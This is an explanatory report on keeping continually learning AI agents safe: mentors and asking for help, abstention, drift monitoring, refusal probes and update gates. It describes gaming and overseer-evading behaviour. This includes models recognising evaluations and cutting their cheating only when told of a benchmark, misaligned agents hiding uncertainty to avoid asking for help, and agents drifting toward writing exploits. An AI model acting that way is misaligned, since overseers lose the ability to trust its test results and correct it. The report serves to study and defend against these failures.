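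If developers know that an agent could learn the wrong goal from its training levels, they can add levels that separate that goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent find it anywhere in a new level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used an adversary to choose training levels on which the agent was doing badly, which made levels that separate the two goals more common. When such levels were rare in one maze-like game, most methods of this kind did better after 200 million training steps than ordinary training did after 1,500 million. But these methods need at least some levels that separate the goals, and in an open world developers cannot list in advance every situation where the goals differ.

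Continued learning doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself either. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin while training on the new levels without rewards, but nothing in the data favoured the coin over the wall, so the preference had to come from the design of the method.

Modern robot models show a similar pattern. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) tested two, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and found that both performed better under cosmetic changes than under changes that required different actions. When objects swapped places or the task changed, their scores fell by at least 42 points, and their failures resembled behaviour from their training.

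### When the CoinRun agent asks for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose its next move. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given number of requests.

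They started with five measures of confidence, including the highest probability and the entropy. Asking for help always beat never asking, and the five measures did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed.

The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, which did better, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. The coin covers so few pixels that the background may have outweighed it in the image. Still, neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did much better than all five confidence measures, probably because it brought in the mentor before the agent had passed the coin.

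To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two decision-makers directly on the new levels, which a real deployment wouldn't allow. Both did far better than everything else. The first one, which saw the game image, asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second one, which saw only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The second one had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

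This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The coin was always next to the wall during training, so the agent could earn the full reward without representing it. A detector that relies on an agent's features will therefore miss whatever the agent learned to ignore, which is often what causes goal misgeneralisation.

Czempin and colleagues followed this up in a 2026 paper that is not yet public, but Plaut describes its results. This time, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level after the first request. Model disagreement and Deep-SVDD did not beat handing randomly chosen levels to the mentor at the start. The best results came from two very simple rules, which were to ask for help when the highest probability was low and to ask with a small fixed probability at every step.

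Under the fixed-probability rule, the agent in effect asks when a level takes too long. If it asks with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it has asked by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>. With *q* = 0.002, that is about 10% for a level that takes 50 steps and 63% for an agent that has been stuck at the wall for 500. Plaut points out that this works only because the wall is harmless. If reaching the wrong goal killed the character, a rule that usually asks after the agent gets there would be useless.

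### Do language models know when to ask?

A language model also gives probabilities to its possible answers. Plaut and two co-authors tested whether these probabilities indicate which answers are right, using 15 models and multiple-choice questions from five datasets. If a model is well calibrated, answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time. Models adapted for chat were poorly calibrated, but their higher-probability answers were more often correct, especially in more capable models. A developer could therefore use the probability to decide when a model should ask for help, but not as the actual chance that an answer is right.

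Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than an agent's work, where the need to ask may appear only halfway through. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents ask when they need to, using tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent discovers only as it explores. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were worth asking and the share of problems that the agent asked about. If an agent asks ten questions, and four of them cover four of a task's five problems, these shares are 0.4 and 0.8, and the score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53. An agent that asks about everything gets a low score, as does one that guesses silently. A score like this would have penalised Composer, Cursor's coding agent, when it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

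Continual learning could also make low confidence a less useful warning. Tent and test-time reinforcement learning both make a model more confident in answers it already favours, so an agent that keeps learning this way may become less likely to ask about inputs it has misread for months.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

When an agent recognises an unfamiliar situation, the classical way for it to learn what to do is trial and error. There is a large body of mathematics about how well this works, most of it based on regret, the gap between the agent's results and those of a good reference policy (a rule for choosing actions). An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero.

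An agent can meet that standard while its total number of mistakes keeps growing. If it makes √*T* mistakes in *T* steps, it makes 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is fine for recommending films. For a surgical robot, the total matters, because later successful operations can't make up for a fatal mistake.

Small risks also accumulate over many steps. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a chance of 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 37% of getting through 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance, it would need a risk of about one in a million per step.

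Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can ensure that an agent acts safely in an unfamiliar situation. For example, an agent might face two unmarked doors, one leading permanently to heaven and the other permanently to hell. It can only find out which is which by opening one, and then it is too late to use the information. Some theories avoid the problem by judging the agent only against what was still possible after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in hell scores perfectly, because nothing it could do there would help.

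### A guarantee that depends on a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do. Take an imaginary delivery drone that reads the wind speed before each trip and decides whether to fly. At step *t* it sees an input *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and chooses an action *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, or asks the mentor and copies the answer. The payoff μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of these payoffs, so regret is

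*R*<sub>*T*</sub> = ∏ μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)) − ∏ μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the action the mentor would take. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the drone has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. The drone never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a crash happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

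For those answers to be useful, they have to carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation and write it as

|μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*)) − μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left side is how much safety the drone loses in situation *x* by using the advice it got in situation *x*′. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*. If *L* is 0.001 per km/h, using advice it got in a wind 3 km/h stronger or weaker reduces safety by at most 0.3 percentage points.

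Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. Unless the agent keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate forever, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose the range of wind speeds is divided into 10,000 narrow bands, and a coin toss decides whether flying or staying put is right in each. With *L* = 1 and the whole range scaled to a length of 1, a wrong choice carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. In a million trips the drone asks 1,000 questions, and each answer reveals the right action in only one band. It therefore has to guess on about 900,000 trips and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about *e*<sup>−450,000/40,000</sup> = *e*<sup>−11.25</sup>, or 1 in 77,000. The drone could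 ask more often, but unless the number of questions grows as fast as the number of trips, the worst case can always have more bands than the drone has questions.

The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Policies of the form "fly if the wind is below some speed" have a VC dimension of 1. At any single wind speed, some of these policies result in flying and others in staying, but none results in staying at 20 km/h and flying at 40 km/h. The VC dimension of the coin-toss policies grows without limit as the number of bands increases.

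Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, provided the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated on particular values. The same holds for arbitrary inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Ordinary learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, works under these same conditions, so avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary learning when there is a mentor and local generalisation.

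### How the algorithm decides to ask

The drone starts with a set of candidate policies. On a few randomly chosen trips, it asks the mentor and gives less weight to the candidates that would have answered differently. On the other trips, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that candidate proposes.

Before acting, it applies a familiarity test. It looks up situations in which it had asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose the action it is now considering. If even the nearest of these is too far away, it asks. In symbols, it asks when

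min ‖*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x*‖ > ε<sup>1/*n*</sup>

where *x* runs over those earlier situations, *n* is the number of features and ε sets how strict the test is. Suppose the mentor has told the drone to fly at 5, 12 and 20 km/h, and the limit is 5 km/h. If the drone considers flying at 23 km/h, the nearest case is 3 km/h away, so it flies. At 35 km/h the nearest is 15 km/h away, so it asks.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity test limits the harm each one can do, since the mentor approved the same action in a similar situation. The product of these two limits approaches zero. How strict the test is depends on the planned number of steps, so a drone that will fly for ten years has to be more cautious from its first day than one that will fly for a month.

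The algorithm's test counts only the mentor's answers as experience, so an action never becomes familiar just because the agent has done it many times. The household robot, by contrast, was treating its own mistake as experience when it labelled water bowls passable after driving into them.

### When actions change what comes next

This theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If the drone flies into a narrow valley that the mentor would have avoided, the theorem only compares its actions there with what the mentor would do once in the valley. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this weakness. The agent and the mentor start from the same place and each follow their own path, so getting into a bad position counts against the agent. Some moves can't be reversed, and nobody resets the agent.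 The agent also has to earn rewards, such as completed deliveries, so a drone that never flies would fail.

The proof builds the algorithm in stages. It starts with a standard learner that is given the right answer at every step, then limits the answers to random steps, then adds the familiarity test. The last stage extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards, without changing the algorithm. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one that treats leaving the mentor's kind of path as the catastrophe. An agent that rarely leaves that kind of path collects nearly the same rewards as the mentor.

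The guarantee about rewards is weaker than the one about catastrophe, because the average regret per step approaches zero but the total does not. But Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards while needing less and less help in an unknown environment where some mistakes are permanent and infinitely many situations are possible.

### What a real deployment could break

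The theorems don't require a safe mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so it may copy the mentor's mistakes. For high-stakes work, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe. Most of the assumptions behind both theorems could fail in practice.

| The proofs assume that | In a real deployment |
|---|---|
| The mentor answers before the agent acts | Nobody may be on duty, or the situation may move too fast |
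| The mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation | People change their minds, and right answers change |
| Advice carries over to similar situations | A tiny difference may reverse the right action |
| The agent measures similarity perfectly | Its features may leave out what matters |
| The agent sees the full situation | It may have no sensor for the damage it does |
| The agent knows a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's | Nobody can write down such a class for human judgement |
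| Inputs aren't too concentrated, or the class meets the stricter condition | An attacker may choose exact inputs |

The assumption about similarity is probably the most serious. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that stored size as a plain number would wrongly treat the two as similar. The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not an explanation of why that distance matters. Plaut and colleagues admit that this still amounts to having a perfect OOD detector, and the CoinRun agent shows that a detector can be far from perfect.

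A fixed mentor is a particular problem for an agent that stays in use for years. If the right answer to an old question has changed, as in the password function example, the familiarity test would match the question perfectly to last year's and allow the outdated answer. The agent might still learn about the change from its occasional random questions, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

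The agent may also need help for a very long time. In the 2025 theorem, the upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features. With one feature, such as wind speed, the number of steps has to grow 16-fold to halve that limit. With ten features, it has to grow about four-million-fold. This is a worst-case limit, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of existing examples would improve it a lot. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

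### Acting without a mentor

If nobody is available to ask, an agent can abstain, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy known to be safe. But an agent that always abstains in unfamiliar situations never learns which ones it could have handled, like the household robot that avoided soft toys.

Plaut describes an algorithm for handling unfamiliar situations that he and Sarah Liaw published in 2026. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while following the policy can earn a positive reward or a very large negative one. The agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, but it doesn't know how well its policy will work there and can't find out by abstaining.

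The algorithm divides situations into small regions and explores only those close to what the agent already knows. It commits in each of these regions until it has enough evidence that the region is bad, and it always abstains in very unfamiliar situations. Staying close limits the damage if rewards change gradually with distance. Suppose the reward is positive in a fully familiar situation and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. At a distance of 0.5, committing can lose at most 1. The longer the agent expects to operate, the further it can explore from what it knows.

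Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret approaches zero, this time compared with the best possible choices between committing and abstaining. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which is false if the agent's own actions affect which situations it meets next. It also assumes that the agent has a safe fallback. A greeting robot can stand still, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

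Abstaining is easier for language agents, because they can often just quit a task. Plaut reports that Bonagiri and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks from ToolEmu. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Some agents were told only that they could quit, while others were told to quit in specific cases, such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

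| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The precise instructions raised safety by 0.64 on average in the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, though some of these lost more helpfulness than the Llama and Qwen models did. Taken literally, the instructions would make an agent quit nearly every task, because almost any action could have a negative consequence. Helpfulness barely fell, so the models must have applied them less literally.

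Plaut notes that the safety gain might come from any reminder to be careful, not from quitting itself, because the experiment didn't compare the instruction to quit with a safety warning that left quitting out. The experiment also used only one benchmark, and the agents didn't learn during it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, stored successes made agents more likely to act, so an instruction to quit might have less effect after months of use, but adding one takes so little effort that it is still worth trying.

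### Slow help and agents that don't want it

Asking people for help is slow and expensive. A car can't wait a minute for advice about an object on the road, and one person can't answer thousands of agents at once. Plaut replies that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, and that in high-stakes work nobody should deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise. He also expects commercial pressure on companies to deploy such agents anyway, so he studies abstention as well. His reply is reasonable for a hospital, but it limits how many agents the hospital can run. It also doesn't help when every available action, including waiting, is risky.

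A harder objection is that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut agrees that it probably would. He proposes having agents ask for help as part of training, which can continue after release, rather than as a way to catch a misaligned agent after release. The aim is to build an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask.

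The coffee robot shows how that reason could work. Suppose making the coffee earns 1 point, breaking a vase that matters loses 10, and asking loses 0.1. If the robot estimates a 20% chance that the vase matters, pushing it aside is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average. Asking first, and making the coffee only if the owner says the vase doesn't matter, is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the robot asks.

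With these numbers, the robot asks only if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the vase matters. Under this rule, the CoinRun agent wouldn't have asked about the coin, because it didn't represent the coin. A robot that keeps learning could also stop asking. If its owner says twenty times in a row that a vase doesn't matter, its estimate might fall below 1%, and it would push the next vase aside even if that one was valuable.

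## How can operators notice that a deployed agent has drifted?

Operators can't count on an agent to report its own drift, since it would have to judge itself with the weights and memories that have changed. They have to monitor it from outside, tracking its inputs and its behaviour separately. Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, refused 20 of every 1,000 requests in January and 10 of every 1,000 in June. Operators can't tell from the refusal count alone whether fewer users now ask for malware or CodeBot has started writing it.

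### Betting that the inputs have changed

An ordinary statistical test gives too many false alarms if an operator keeps repeating it. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a fresh test each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating evidence of a distribution shift as a gambler's winnings. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a recent version.

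The operator chooses a score that a program can compute for every input, such as the entropy of a classifier's prediction, and collects perhaps 1,000 reference scores from a period of normal operation. Each new input gets a rank *p*<sub>*t*</sub>, the share of reference scores that are no higher than its own. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average ½.

The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before seeing each input, that its rank will be high or low. The money then changes according to

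*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> × (1 + η<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*<sub>*t*</sub> − ½))

where η<sub>*t*</sub> is the size and direction of the bet. With a bet of 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. While the inputs stay the same, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. For a 5% limit, the monitor raises the alarm when the gambler has 20 units, and the limit holds however long it runs. If a shift pushed every rank to 0.9, a gambler starting with 1 unit would need nine inputs, because 1.4<sup>9</sup> ≈ 20.7.

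A real reference set is only a sample, so the ranks may average slightly more or less than ½ even without a shift. The test taxes every bet so that the gambler can't profit from this error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the tax cancels any gain from a change of less than about 0.043 in the average rank. Allowing for the chance that the reference set is unrepresentative raises the overall limit on the probability of a false alarm from 5% to just under 10%.

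Late shifts take longer to detect because the gambler loses money before the shift and has to win it back. In one simulation, an earlier method took a median of 24 inputs to detect an immediate shift, but 216 when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. On photographs that suddenly became degraded after 8,000 clean ones, this cut the median delay from 245 images to 51. They also prove that some extra delay for late shifts is unavoidable with this kind of guarantee.

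The mathematics is sound, but the test can only detect shifts that change the score. For an agent that keeps learning, the score also has to come from something fixed, such as a frozen copy of the released version. If the operator used the agent's current confidence as the score, an update to the agent could set off the alarm even if the inputs had not changed.

This monitor would also miss a change in the right answer to an old question. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a version that uses the right answers and can detect such changes, but in use those answers often arrive late or never. For monitoring deployed AI, *WATCH* (2025) develops another variant, which weights the observations.

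An input alarm means that the agent may be learning from unfamiliar data, not that it has drifted. The alarm is a good reason to test the agent's behaviour sooner.

### Repeating the same harmful requests

The most direct way to test an agent's behaviour is to send it a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Even a perfect score can miss a low failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still refuse 300 requests in a row with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%. 300 refusals out of 300 therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If an agent with that score received 10,000 similar requests a day, it could be carrying out nearly 100 of them.

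Comparing two versions takes more probes. To detect a change in the refusal rate from *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>2</sub>, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 99% to 97%, *n* is about 765.

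The formula assumes that each version gets its own random sample of requests. Giving both versions the same requests usually reduces the number needed, because the operator can look only at the requests where the outcome changed. If an update turns 2.2% of requests from refusals into failures and 0.2% from failures into refusals, about 470 shared requests are enough to detect the change.

At Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, running 765 probes on each version means about 3,700 probes a day. This takes little compute if each probe is a single question and answer. But if each probe is a ten-minute task with tools, testing one version takes about 128 hours of agent time, so 26 copies of the agent would have to run in parallel to finish before the next version.

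When updates are small and frequent, consecutive versions are hard to tell apart. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, detecting the first fall, from 99% to 98.9%, takes about 163,000 probes per version. An operator who compares each version only with the previous one might therefore never notice the decline. After 20 updates, or about four days, the rate is down to 97%, and 765 probes per version are enough to detect the fall by comparing the latest version with the original release.

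Such frequent testing brings back the problem of repeated false alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) solves this with the same betting idea. Its test sends each prompt to both the original and the changed model, scores their replies for the behaviour of interest, and bets on differences between the scores. The operator sets in advance how much difference to tolerate, and can stop testing as soon as the winnings reach the alarm level.

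Agents that learn separately for each user are much harder to check for drift, because each one has to be tested separately. Testing the agents of Muse's roughly 4 million users once, with 765 probes each, would take about 3 billion probes. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute. Running the same 765 probes after every update would take about 550 million probes a day. Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually.

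An operator could test a random sample of agents, but the average refusal rate may barely change even if a few agents get much worse. If 2% of the agents fell from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 50%, the overall rate would fall only to about 98%. Detecting that drop would take about 2,400 test requests, and wouldn't identify most of the users whose agents had drifted.

Probes can also change the agent they test. If the agent stores or trains on them, it may learn to pass the test without becoming safer anywhere else. Operators should therefore test a copy and delete it afterwards. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends using fresh test cases alongside a fixed set.

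Some fixed tests go out of date when the world changes. Chan suggests checking relationships that should hold whatever the current right answer is. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even if the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied this to continual learning, and doubts that it would be enough alone.

### Measuring distance from the released version

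The refusal rate can stay the same while the agent changes a lot. If an update makes an agent refuse 5% of requests that it used to answer, and answer 5% that it used to refuse, the two changes cancel out. *RADE* measures the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

The function *g* assigns request *x* an outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. In this example, *D* is 10%. *D* can be high because the agent has improved, so its main use is to pick out requests for someone to inspect. It also misses changes within an outcome. For example, CodeBot could keep answering the same question but start putting a security hole in the code.

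*RADE* compares consecutive versions, but an operator can apply the same formula to the current and released versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes requiring an agent to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers examined, with automatic retesting if it moves too far. In January 2026 it described this idea as not yet fully developed. Operators can easily calculate the distance *D*, but it is hard to know how large a distance is dangerous.

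The distance between an agent's old and new weights is a poor measure of behavioural drift. In the earlier two-weight example, the safety loss had the gradient (2, 1). Changing the weights by (0.001, −0.002) has almost no effect on that loss, while an equally long change of (0.002, 0.001) raises it by about 0.005. If an agent learns only through its memory store, the weight distance is always zero, however much its behaviour changes.

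When an agent's stored memories cause it to drift, it helps to know which memory is responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) builds its training data by changing one retrieved memory at a time and observing how the agent's next actions change. In use, it estimates the risk from each retrieved memory before the agent acts, and neutralises those above a threshold. This could help an operator find one harmful memory among hundreds of useful ones, although Zhao and colleagues found that memories that are harmless individually can do damage together.

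### Checking the features behind refusals

An agent might still pass behavioural tests while the internal features that produce its refusals are weakening. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring those features directly. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that implement refusal, a program could check them after every batch of updates instead of testing the agent on a sample of the unlimited possible prompts.

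Researchers often start with the refusal direction. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average its internal activity for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If the activity consisted of two numbers, averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones would give the direction (2, 0). If an update then moved the harmful average to (2, 2) and left the harmless one unchanged, the direction would become (1, 1). It would have turned by 45 degrees, and its length would have shrunk from 2 to about 1.4. A detector that still used the old direction would measure only half the original difference between the two groups.

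*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the angle and length of the refusal direction, and also removes that direction from the model's activity to see how far refusals fall. If the refusal rate fell from 90% to 9%, for example, refusals would depend heavily on the direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted during further training in all three language models it studied, most sharply in the early stages.

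Still, a change in direction does not prove that there is a problem. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), refusal depends on a structure with several dimensions, not on one feature. *SafeEvo* (2026) found several overlapping circuits, or groups of connected components, that can each support refusals. The make-up of these circuits changes gradually, even during safety training. A monitor that tracks only one circuit could therefore raise an alarm when the model still refuses as it should.

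A monitor can also miss real failures. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied a coding model after further training on harmful data and found that the model could give a harmful answer even after a strong internal signal to begin refusing, in effect starting to refuse and then complying.

Developers might make monitoring more dependable by deliberately building in redundancy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models to have several refusal directions. At the end of training, seven or eight directions in each model were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, even though the model had been updated since researchers identified them. But the models had at most 9 billion weights, and the updates were part of the safety training itself. Nobody has shown that such directions survive months of learning from users. Internal checks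 are promising as an extra warning of drift, but operators still need behavioural tests.

### Simulating months of use before release

All these methods detect drift after it has started. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to work out beforehand how an agent's behaviour could change as it learns, and then to forecast how each deployed agent's behaviour will change.

One proposal is to put copies of an agent through long simulated histories. Evaluators could script the inputs, use simulated users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose its own next task. The agent keeps learning as it would after release, but at intervals the evaluators pause its learning, test its abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue. Shao and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with a customer service agent, whose safety collapsed only after more than 50 rounds.

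Operators can also use the histories to train a forecasting program. Each training example records the agent's state, what it experienced next and how it behaved afterwards. Given a deployed agent's state and likely inputs, the program estimates the agent's future behaviour and how uncertain that estimate is. *SafetyDrift* (2026) makes a more limited forecast, using a chain of probabilities to predict whether an agent will commit a safety violation in the next few steps of a task, even when each step looks acceptable by itself. It found sharp points of no return for some kinds of task.

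Simulated histories are samples too. If 300 of them all end well, the earlier calculation shows that up to about 1% of all such histories could still end badly. That could mean up to about 40,000 of 4 million agents, even if the simulations matched real life perfectly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could make the problem worse. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If two agents' memories differ by 0.1% on some scale and the difference doubles every week, it will grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and the agents may then behave completely differently. Measuring their starting points ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

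The other obstacle is that a learner may have several stable end states. CodeBot might have two, because its answers affect who uses it and therefore what it learns. As a toy model, let *x* be the share of requests for exploits that CodeBot helps with this month, and let next month's share be 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A share that starts at 40% falls to about 35%, then 28%, and eventually approaches zero, while one that starts at 60% rises to about 65%, then 72%, and eventually approaches 100%. An evaluator who only ran simulations starting below 50% would miss the dangerous outcome.

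One pair of diverging histories is enough to show sensitivity, and one bad outcome can reveal another end state. Proving that neither problem exists would require knowing about every possible history. Attackers make this harder because they can search for inputs that the simulations missed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that no general-purpose learner may be able to avoid these obstacles, but say this is an empirical question that trajectory testing would help answer. They also suggest designing learning rules that make small differences shrink over time. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it doesn't yet give operators a forecast they can rely on.

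Existing monitors, such as filters on an agent's output, may not be enough to detect drift. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful for clearly harmful output, but to miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. Developers set up these monitors using the released version, so the monitors can become less accurate as the agent changes.

Researchers test after every learning step when a system learns only a few well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent has too many tasks to cover this way, and that separate learning for each user multiplies the work. The probe counts above support their argument. Developers already explore possible behaviour by attacking and retraining models before release, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say this leaves out information about the particular experiences an agent will have in use. They also see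 trajectory testing as part of the solution to a problem critics raise, that users can already build agents too varied to test in advance.

### When models suspect a test

Probes and simulations are informative only if the agent behaves in them as it does in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results.

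A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

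Newer models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

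A learning agent can get better at recognising tests, especially if it keeps seeing similar probes. This can hide drift more than a constant bias would, because a constant bias would affect every version equally. Suppose an agent's refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 90% in real use, but it recognises 80% of the probes and still refuses 99% of those. The measured rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%. The operator sees a fall of 1.8 points instead of 9, and needs about 900 probes per version to detect it instead of about 100.

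Operators can make probes harder to recognise by basing them on real requests, and they can compare test results with what agents do in production. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI has started tracking the gap between the two directly. If the gap widens from one version to the next, the agent may have drifted, even if its test score is still 99%.

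## Which updates should be allowed to take effect?

Monitoring detects drift in an agent that people are already using. An update gate acts earlier, testing each proposed update and letting it take effect only if it passes. Gates can block many bad updates, but a series of updates can each pass and still leave the agent much worse than it started.

### From proposal to release

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a typical sequence. Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, has found that small changes rarely break anything, and proposes a rule to skip most software tests for them. The operator first freezes the proposal, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results, and then runs the current CodeBot and the changed one on the same new tasks, away from real users. To pass, the changed version has to be clearly better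 at something the operator named in advance, and at most slightly worse at each ability on a protected list. It also has to obey fixed rules, such as which tools it may use, and a high score can't make up for breaking one.

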